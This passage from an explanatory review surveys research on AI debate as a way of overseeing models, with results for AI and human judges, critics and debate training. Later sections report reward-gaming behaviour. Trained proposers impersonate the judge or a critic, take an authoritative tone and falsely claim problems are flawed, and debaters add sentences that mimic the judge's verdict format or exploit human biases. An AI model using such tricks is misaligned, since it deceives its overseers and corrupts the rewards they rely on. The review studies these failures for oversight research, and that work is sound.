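After a consultancy, judges in the three pairs that benefited from debate accepted wrong answers far more often than they rejected right ones. Debate reduced accepted wrong answers from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. The share of right answers they rejected changed by less than three percentage points.

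Elasky and colleagues consider this the more valuable improvement when verdicts are used as rewards. Rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the bad reasoning behind it, while failing to reward a right answer only withholds some reinforcement.

The results are less reassuring when only the wrong answers are counted. The judge in the Opus pair accepted about 70% of the wrong grids after a consultancy and about 47% after a debate. For the larger Qwen judge, the share fell from about 61% to 33%. Debate made these judges considerably better, but a developer who used them to screen answers would still let through between a fifth and a half of the wrong ones.

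For the Opus judge, the benefit of debate depends on the comparison. Debate reduced false acceptances relative to consultancy, where a one-sided defence had led the judge to accept too many wrong grids. When the judge saw only the proposed grid, with no arguments, it accepted about 41% of the wrong grids, fewer than after a debate, but it also rejected about 35% of the right ones. Debate almost eliminated these wrongful rejections, so compared with no arguments, the critic mainly helped the judge accept correct grids.

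### A better critic and a judge who checks

In every pair, the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they assessed a proposed answer. This advantage may be why critics help, but it can't explain why two pairs gained nothing when the others benefited.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps an AI judge when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer. The judge also has to check the critic's claim instead of repeating or dismissing it. The researchers call this combination a usable advantage.

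In the next table, the critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the judge's when the judge reads only the answer, calculated approximately from the counts in the paper. The middle column shows how much the judge improved when it also read the critic's opening statement. The last column shows how often the judge did some of its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Pair | Critic's lead | Gain from critic's opening | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
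|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +19 | +18.5 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini | +16 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus | +12 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss | −6 | −1.6 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1 | +2.3 | 67% → 53% |

The paper describes the gpt-oss critic as only slightly worse than its judge, but by the published counts it was about six points worse. In either case the critic was weaker than the judge, so the judge had nothing to learn from it.

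One of the programming debates shows how a critic changed the judge's behaviour. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below a minimum, but it set that minimum too low. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge re-ran the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, which is five for three nodes, the judge derived it for itself, made up a test case that neither debater had tried, and saw the program fail.

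In the other debate, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that the program would fail when the input was zero, but misstated what the program would print. The judge drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed the right answer. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

The checking rates come from Claude Opus, which filled in a questionnaire about each transcript. Each figure for the programming pairs is based on 51 to 89 transcripts. No human has yet verified a sample of these reviews, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. But the drop from 82% to 31% is too large for sampling error to explain, and a reviewer that was equally strict or lenient throughout would not have produced it.

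A harder problem is that the two conditions always occurred together: each pair had either both a strong critic and a judge that checked, or neither. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether both conditions are necessary. We also can't separate the effect of either one from that of general ability, because the three pairs that gained were the most capable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and, with only five pairs, call their rule a hypothesis that fits their data, not an established law.

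In the table's three successful pairs, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so its gain was close to the critic's lead. A judge that simply copied the critic would have scored about the same. The transcripts suggest that these judges were checking the critic's claims rather than copying them, but their scores alone would look much the same if they had learned to trust a good critic. The difference becomes very important if a critic might mislead the judge on purpose, which no critic in this experiment had a reason to do.

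### One criticism is enough

The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. For the three pairs that gained from debate, Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening. The judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of tasks, and macro-F1 did not detectably differ. For the smaller Qwen pair, the rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without making the judge more accurate.

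Criticizing and judging an existing answer was cheaper than running a full debate. It cost about $0.13 per puzzle instead of $0.49 for the Gemini pair, and $0.76 instead of $1.55 for Opus.

This result is also awkward for the theory of debate, which relies on the back-and-forth. If one statement is enough, then criticism, an older and simpler idea, is what helped the judge. But rebuttals may add little on these tasks, as on the school mathematics problems in earlier tests. A critic who has found an input on which a program fails can say so in a sentence, and the judge can try it. Rebuttals might matter more for answers whose flaws take several steps to expose, or in training, where a critic who expects a reply may learn to make more careful claims. The researchers leave the effect on training open.

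### How much depends on the judge and its instructions

How much a critic helps depends heavily on how well the judge does without one. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pair with a stronger judge, with a simpler prompt, and with both. The original prompt included instructions for the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and test the program independently.

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain |
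|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 |

The score after debate barely changes. The gain shrinks because the judge gets better at assessing answers without a critic, and in the last row the gain is no longer statistically significant. About half of the original gain came from a prompt that made the smaller judge too suspicious when it saw only one side.

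The original prompt could also lead the judge to invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming that a bug would corrupt a list, although the line just above prevented this. Removing the demanding instructions helped this judge, but the same change made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because it stopped writing its verdicts in a form the software could read.

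Results for other AI judges have varied as much. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one judge will hold for another, or even for the same judge with new instructions.

### Checking a new pair before relying on it

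Elasky and colleagues propose that developers test for the two conditions before using debate to grade work. On a small set of tasks of the intended kind with known answers, the developer measures whether the critic does better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. If either condition is missing, more rounds of debate are unlikely to help.

Suppose a company wants to use a small, trusted model to accept or reject database queries written by a stronger model. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the proposal.

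1. The company collects 400 past requests for which it can establish whether a query is correct. The strong model writes a query for each, and 280 are right and 120 wrong.
2. The judge sees each request and query, with no arguments. It accepts 252 of the right queries and 72 of the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.66.
3. A separate copy of the strong model acts as critic and says whether it agrees with each query. It agrees with 266 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.86. The critic leads by 20 points, so there is something for the judge to gain.
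4. The judge sees the queries again, now with the critic's opening statement. It accepts 263 of the right ones and 34 of the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.84.
5. Reviewers read a sample of the judge's explanations from steps 2 and 4, and count how often it ran through the query itself or tried the critic's counterexample. If the judge did so in 90% of cases without the critic and 88% with it, the pair passes. If the share fell from 80% to 30%, as it roughly did with gpt-oss, the company should change the judge or its instructions and start again.

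Step 1 is hard because the answer key may contain errors. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the researchers found that a judge accepted 90% of wrong answers after reading a debate, compared with 30% when it had no arguments to read. They traced this to faulty task descriptions and tests. When they later had AI reviewers check all 1,140 tasks, the reviewers flagged problems in 57%. With errors like these in the key, the company may reject a good critic because its correct judgments are marked wrong.

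Sample size also matters. With 120 puzzles, the confidence intervals for debate's gain were 17 to 20 points wide. With 976 programs, the interval for the larger Qwen pair was about 7 points wide. With 400 queries, the company could be confident that a 20-point lead is real, but probably not that a 4-point lead is. It also isn't clear how large a lead is needed, because the critics in the study led either by at least 12 points or by no more than 1.

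The check could miss a judge that copies the critic's verdict every time. Such a judge would score 0.86 in step 4, which looks excellent. Only the reading in step 5 could reveal the copying, and it might not, because an explanation can describe a check that never took place. The company could easily fill this gap with a sixth step, in which it instructs some critics to object to queries it knows are right and approve queries it knows are wrong. A judge that checks should resist at least some of these false verdicts, while one that copies will repeat them all. The result would tell the company much more about whether the judge can supervise an untrusted model. That is the reason for having a separate judge, since the company could use the critic's verdicts directly if it trusted the critic.

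A pass applies only to the models, instructions and type of work that the company tested. The company should repeat the check whenever it changes any of these, because the gain changed considerably when the researchers rewrote a prompt.

### Opposition or a second opinion?

A critic adds more computation, another model's view, a response to the particular answer, and possibly a motive to find fault. It would be useful to know which of these the judge needs.

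More computation and a second independent view don't seem to be enough to help a judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second, independent consultant, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points, and the smaller Qwen judge's fell by 5.6 points. The larger judge did benefit when the critic responded to the answer being judged.

The motive to find fault doesn't explain much either, because these critics had little of it. They could agree with the proposer, and the prompts for the programming tasks described the exchange as a collaborative review in which both sides could win. The critic did well by being right about the program, whether or not it agreed with the proposer. These incentives are quite different from those of the original game, in which the two sides had opposed rewards.

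Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested the effect of opposition more directly. They gave two strong models difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one model was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds. In the other condition, called disagreement resolution, the models worked together. In each round, both listed their points of conflict, said who had the better argument on each, and either kept their own answer or adopted the other's. The models stopped when they agreed, or after five rounds, and a weaker judge then gave the final answer.

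The researchers used two pairs of strong models and two small judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
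| Stronger of the two models, no judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets. Debate also did worse than showing the judge two independent opinions. With debate, the judge scored 49.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from picking a debater at random, since one of the two was always right. The judge did better with debate than alone mostly because the debaters had narrowed several options down to two.

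This is strong evidence against forced opposition in front of a judge who can't follow the argument, but much weaker evidence that disagreement resolution is a better form of *oversight*. The two strong models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the answer they agreed on in 605 of 607 cases, so it had little influence on the outcome. The method resembles group discussions meant to make several models more accurate together, and its success depends on whether the models persuade each other of the right answer.

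GPT-4o adopted its partner's answer in about 86% of its moves, including many where its own answer had been right. Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both models settle on the wrong answer, and the judge offered almost no protection against these. On average, the procedure was slightly less accurate than always accepting the stronger model's answer.

That last comparison is a little unfair, since nobody would know in advance which model was stronger on these questions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on a subset where each model was right about half the time, so always trusting the same one would score around 50%. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in eleven of the twelve combinations. It averaged about 59%, so the discussion did help reveal the right answer, at least when the models were trying to find it.

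The result also varied with the judge's strength. With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, but with the two stronger groups of judges it was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. This fits what Elasky and colleagues found, since a judge must be able to test the critic's claims before it can benefit from a disagreement.

On this evidence, an honest and able critic only needs to examine the answer at hand and be free to say what it finds, without having to oppose it. But the argument for opposition was always about models that may not be honest, and Jiang and colleagues assume that their consultants follow instructions and reason reliably. They think a dishonest model would harm both methods to a similar degree. That seems doubtful, because if one model argues for a falsehood in a debate, the other still has to oppose it and the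 judge hears both sides. In disagreement resolution, a persuasive liar only has to convince its partner, after which the judge will accept the result more than 99% of the time. A simple experiment could settle this by instructing one of the two models to argue for a false answer and measuring which method loses more accuracy.

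## When debate helps a human judge

The judges in the 2018 proposal were meant to be people, and a developer who doesn't trust any AI judge will still need human ones. Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so there are fewer of them and they involve small groups of people. The first ones found no benefit from debate.

### Short debates, then longer ones

In 2022 Alicia Parrish, Samuel Bowman and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. People who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the passage then tried to pick the right answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but excerpts that a human reader had picked from the passage did. In a follow-up the same year, each side also responded to the other's argument,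 and the judges again did no better.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with the same kind of question. They used practised human debaters, let the exchange run for several rounds, and allowed the judge to ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024. Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question.

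The 2022 and 2023 experiments differ in too many ways to show which change made debate work. Parrish's finding about excerpts suggests that good evidence may matter more than good arguing. All of these experiments also relied on an information gap, so they provide little evidence about debates with a capability gap.

### One hundred unfamiliar claims

Carro and colleagues tested debate without hiding any text from the judge. Their study, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted for 2026, covers ten developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of specific claims, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, each defending one claim. One true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.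 The false claim paired with it is that the government only supported exploratory research and then lost interest. In that debate, the truthful side pointed to Concorde, and its opponent replied that you cannot ban something that "doesn't functionally exist."

The study analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments. Each person chose between two claims, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The table covers the four groups that answered the same question both times. The numbers of people who changed their minds are calculated from the published percentages.

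| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The study's main result, in the second row, is a 16-point rise that remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .028). Consultancy brought no gain, which is hardly surprising because the researchers assigned the consultant its side. Consultants still changed many minds, in both directions, and people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

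In a group of 92, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and this group happened to start unusually low. But the people in the last two rows went through the same steps up to that point, so their answers can serve as a check. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with debate correcting 58 people and misleading 25. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline gain, but it comes from 324 people and is much less likely to be luck.

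A final accuracy of 59% is still low for a supervisor, perhaps partly because the judges were told not to look anything up. In the hidden-text experiments a judge could rely on verified quotations, but here one debater said that Concorde flew and the other implied that it didn't. A supervisor with a search engine would settle that quickly. The answer key may also contain some errors, since the researchers wrote the claims and no outside expert checked them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

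A fifth group of 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because the final score is close to that of the main debate group. However, the test of whether these people beat chance gave p = 1.0 after correction, and the uncertainty range for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The similar scores therefore don't establish that the benefit carries over.

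### What people believe beforehand

About half of the judges held a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the three debate groups combined, these judges rose from 28% to 44%, while judges with a true general belief rose from 65% to 70%. Debate therefore helped the judges with false beliefs more, though they also had more room to improve, and on average they still leaned toward the wrong answer.

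Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and, later, climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, judges were about ten points more accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. The gain was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics.

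A likely explanation for the difference is how firmly people held their beliefs. Few people have a settled opinion about mirror molecules, and Carro's judges were only about 58% confident before they read anything, whereas many people had argued about COVID-19 for years. If this is right, debate corrects weakly held beliefs better than firm ones. It would then be more useful to a supervisor reading about an unfamiliar protein than to one who has spent a career on a rival theory. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation is a guess that needs testing.

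Supervisors usually also know that the AI model is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects their judgement. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. A language model's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question a model freely, and half first read an argument for each of the two possible answers, in effect a single-turn debate.

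People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so using its answers directly would have been slightly more accurate than relying on either group. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others, so the arguments did seem to help in the cases that matter for oversight. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

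The second experiment replaced the two arguments with advice on what to check. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The model also wrote half of them a list of points to look up. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Both groups grew more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

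Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 question-answering experiments by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People working with the model may have done better because they answered when they happened to know the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. That advantage disappears as models come to know everything their users know.

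Deferring to a model would also have beaten debate in Carro's experiment. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the claims without reading any debate, while people were right on 59% of the same claims. Human judges are still useful, because a supervisor who suspects a model of misleading people can't settle the matter by asking it. But human verdicts of this quality would be a very noisy reward for training a model that can already produce the right answer.

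### Arguments built to mislead

The debaters in these studies tried to persuade, but nobody had given them tricks to use. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave their debaters tricks in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had wrongly suspected that person. The judge had not read the story and saw six turns of debate.

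In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later turns to exploit a known weakness in human judgement:

- anchoring, which ties later reasoning to the facts the judge heard first
- verbosity, which adds words and supporting detail
- fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalization
- jargon, which dresses the same argument in legal or forensic terms

They applied each trick in two versions, sometimes to the truthful side and sometimes to the other. Together with four untouched debates, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a bonus for naming the culprit.

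The rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Across the manipulated debates, people chose that side about 59% of the time. The four tricks had similar effects, between 7 and 11 points, but there were too few judges per trick to show that any one of them works.

The effect was less even than the average suggests. In the untouched debates, 70.8% of people chose the side that spoke first. When Liu and colleagues rewrote that side's arguments, the figure was 66.9%, so the manipulation did not help it. When they rewrote the second speaker's arguments, the first speaker's share fell to 49.7%. The manipulation apparently helped only the side that would otherwise have lost, although with 72 people in the untouched group this may be partly noise. The researchers had also tested the manipulated debates on six AI judges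 and kept only those that swayed at least one judge in the intended direction and none in the other. The 8.6-point average therefore describes manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge. A dishonest debater with access to similar AI judges could select its arguments in the same way.

The paper's title overstates its evidence, because the tricks also worked for the truthful side and the study did not train any model to use them. The paper gives little attention to a more worrying result, which is that people named the culprit correctly only about 51% of the time in the four untouched debates. That is no better than chance, though the debates may have helped somewhat, since the study had no group that judged without one.

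The reported effect of speaking order is also hard to interpret. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, so these figures compare two stories with two others, and the stories varied widely in difficulty. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

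### What protected some judges

After giving their verdict, people said whether they had noticed biased reasoning and on which side. The 30% who correctly named the rewritten side had sided with it less often than the others had (48% compared with 63%). But they were about as accurate as the others in identifying the culprit (52% compared with 51%). This makes sense because the tricks were used for the true side as often as for the false one, and someone who distrusts wordy arguments will reject good ones along with bad ones.

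It is unclear whether noticing the bias protected anyone. Judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased. Nearly half of those who read a debate with no added bias also reported bias.

The study detected no benefit from experience. People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than those who had not, and people who knew the particular trick were just as likely to follow it as those who did not. People who knew detective stories well did somewhat worse than those who did not (42% compared with 58%).

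Accuracy was more closely related to the kind of evidence people relied on. Those who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. In a story about a stolen necklace, the useful clue was a set of marks left in a thick carpet by pointed heels. Of the people who reasoned from physical evidence in that story, 85% named the culprit, while many of the others suspected an innocent colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. But almost all of the physical-evidence answers came from the two easier stories, and in one of those they were no more accurate than other answers. People who reasoned from physical evidence also followed the rewritten side as often as anyone else.

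Only eight people in manipulated debates based their verdict mainly on an inconsistency, and two of them sided with the rewritten argument. Eight is too few to conclude anything, though the result fits the idea that judges should compare each debater's statements with its earlier ones. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. Nobody has yet shown that a checklist would help in a debate, and the freelancers who received a list of points to check did no better with it.

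### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Most debate experiments use AI judges because thousands of their verdicts cost less than a hundred human ones. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people and to eight AI models, so the two can be compared. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the debate. The last column covers judges with a false general belief, which the researchers had to impose on the AI judges through the prompt.

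| Judge | No belief imposed: before → after | False general belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People, three groups combined | 48 → 59 | 28 → 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 → 90 | 17 → 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 → 96 | 6 → 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 → 91 | 4 → 20 |
| GPT-4o | 86 → 85 | 18 → 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 → 79 | 13 → 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 → 63 | 25 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 → 59 | 45 → 14 |
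| Gemma-3-4B | 72 → 48 | 11 → 18 |

In the middle column, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. The small models at the bottom responded largely to the order of the arguments. Without an imposed belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%.

The AI judges here are poor stand-ins for a supervisor who lacks the relevant knowledge, because they had probably seen most of these facts in training. Telling a model to hold a false belief doesn't really fix this. The prompt asked the judges to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a model that sticks to its false belief may just be following instructions. Even for a single model, GPT-5.2, the effect of debate depended on whether the false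 belief was imposed: debate raised its accuracy in its normal state and lowered it under the imposed belief.

In other studies, the difference between human and AI judges isn't constant, so one can't simply correct for it. Khan's human judges did about 12 points better than the AI judges after a debate. In Rahman's study, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and opinions scored 78.5%, while real people scored 70.1%.

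For a developer, it matters more that AI judges rank the methods in the same order as people than that they get the same scores. In Khan's experiments, where the text was hidden from the judges, debate came out ahead for both. The rankings differed in Carro's study, where people improved only with debate but Claude Sonnet 4 did no better after a debate than after a consultancy. A developer could reasonably use AI judges to discard formats that obviously fail, then test the remaining formats with a sample of people judging the same debates. It would be most useful to compare the verdicts debate by debate, because if people and AI judges go wrong on different debates, an AI judge's good record is no evidence about the debates that fool people.

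### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a panel would judge better than one person. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and 65.3% was the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study.

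Most of that improvement comes from the debate, not from the voting. These groups regroup judgments from the experiments in the first table, so they are not new evidence that debate works. The voting itself added about what simple probability predicts. If three people are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.586, the combined accuracy of individual judges, this gives 0.628, almost exactly the 62.5% that the groups achieved.

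The same formula shows when a panel does harm. On the hardest detective story in Liu's study, 29% of the people who explained their verdicts named the culprit. A majority of three such people would be right only about 20% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse. Voting removes mistakes that only a few judges make, but it amplifies mistakes that most of them share, which in theory a dishonest debater would learn to exploit.

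Discussion did not help people either. Groups of two to four talked online for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose by about five points. A developer who wants several opinions should probably collect them before anyone talks.

Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy in one study but not in the other. Among Carro's human judges, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but this meant discarding almost three quarters of the verdicts. In Liu's study, people who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. The obvious difference is that most of Liu's judges had read an argument designed to mislead, which is when a supervisor would most need confidence to be a reliable guide.

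Panels of AI judges mostly did no better than single judges. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not detectably better than three, whether they voted or talked. When the majority of a three-copy panel had been made to hold a false belief, the panel's vote was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, because the copy in the minority usually gave in, whether or not it was right.

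A mixed panel of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58% to 64% by discussing the debate, while a panel of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. The researchers did not test a mixed panel that votes without discussion, which is the combination the rest of their evidence favours.

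## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Training differs from most of the experiments so far because the judge's verdicts change how the debaters argue. A model produces many arguments, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether they scored well because they were sound or because the judge is biased toward them.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of wrong answers that end with a certain confident phrase and 30% of other wrong answers. If an untrained model uses the phrase in 1% of its answers, the judge will accept 30.5% of its wrong answers in a test, and nobody will notice the phrase. Training on the judge's verdicts then rewards answers with the phrase more, so the model uses it more often. Once every answer ends with the phrase, the judge accepts 80% of the wrong ones. The test result was accurate only for the model before training.

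Adding a single sentence to a debater's speech can make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024) describes adding a sentence to the speeches of debaters who were defending wrong answers, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. One version restated the question and called the debater's answer correct. Another copied the format the judge used to announce a winner. Each raised the judge's error rate by ten percentage points. The researchers thought of these sentences themselves, and a model in training gets many thousands of attempts to find others.

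For this reason, Kenton and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that their tests of untrained debaters gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, which has to explain how training would teach a model the right answers as well as how to check them.

### The first attempts

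Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train a version of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories the judge could not read, and described the work in Anthropic's autumn 2023 debate progress update. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this work found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy.

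Arnesen's group used the same kind of question and did find an improvement. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, in debates against copies of itself. For each speech, they estimated how confident the judge would be in that side by the end of the debate, and used this as the reward *r*. They then compared pairs of speeches for the same side and trained the model towards a target probability of preferring speech 1 to speech 2:

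P(speech 1 preferred) = σ(γ r₁ − γ r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. Standard direct preference optimisation uses only which speech was better. The modified version also uses how much better it was, and the model trained with it won more debates.

The judge became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained, although their training used no answer key. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar improvement. Letting the judge read two independent consultants side by side closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. In the group's earlier experiments, where each side spoke only once, it closed the gap entirely. Much of debate's apparent benefit may therefore come from letting the judge compare two cases. However,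 the judge became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but not as consultants did, even when it could compare two of them.

The experiment provides little evidence about how a weak judge would handle a strong debater, because the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable than the debaters. Their only advantage was that they could read the story. The researchers had also fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, after which the two added sentences no longer swayed it and it no longer tended to side with consultants. Developers should do the same if they can, but a judge that resists two known tricks may still fall for new ones that the trained model finds.

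### Training on the judge's verdicts alone

The most thorough training experiment to date is the August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge stayed frozen, meaning that its own weights never changed. Working alone, it solved about two thirds of the problems. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

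- A: the proposer writes a solution and the judge gives a verdict, which is ordinary RLAIF.
- AB: a critic attacks the solution before the judge gives a verdict.
- ABA: the proposer also answers the critic.
- Answer key: the proposer earns a reward whenever its final answer is correct, with no judge involved.

As described earlier, the proposer's reward is *r*, the share of eight verdicts in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. One model plays both roles under different prompts. In either role it can reason privately at any length, but the judge and the opponent see only the finished text.

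To train a turn, the researchers hold everything before it fixed, sample several versions of that turn, and continue the debate from each one to a verdict. In AB, about half of each batch trains the model to solve problems and the rest trains it to criticise solutions.

The study measures success differently from most earlier work. Arnesen's group asked whether the judge picked the right side, whereas the DeepMind team mainly want a better proposer, since they would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic after training. In their post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may even lie, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

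As mentioned earlier, AB debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, with a peak accuracy on new problems of 74.7% against 72.6% for RLAIF.

The estimate is based on three RLAIF runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, when attempts at a hard problem tend to all fail.

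### Knowing when to stop

The two-point gain matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Under RLAIF, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. Under debate, the correlation lasted much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

The researchers could find the RLAIF peak because they had an answer key. A developer training a model to write research reports would see only the reward, which is highest when the judge is fooled most often. The developer wouldn't know when to stop training, and would probably end up with a worse model than the 72.6% suggests. With debate, the developer could stop too late and still lose little accuracy.

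The proposers trained by RLAIF learned crude tricks, such as adopting an authoritative tone and inserting comments into their solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. Some claimed the problem itself was flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained by debate still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but they did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic.

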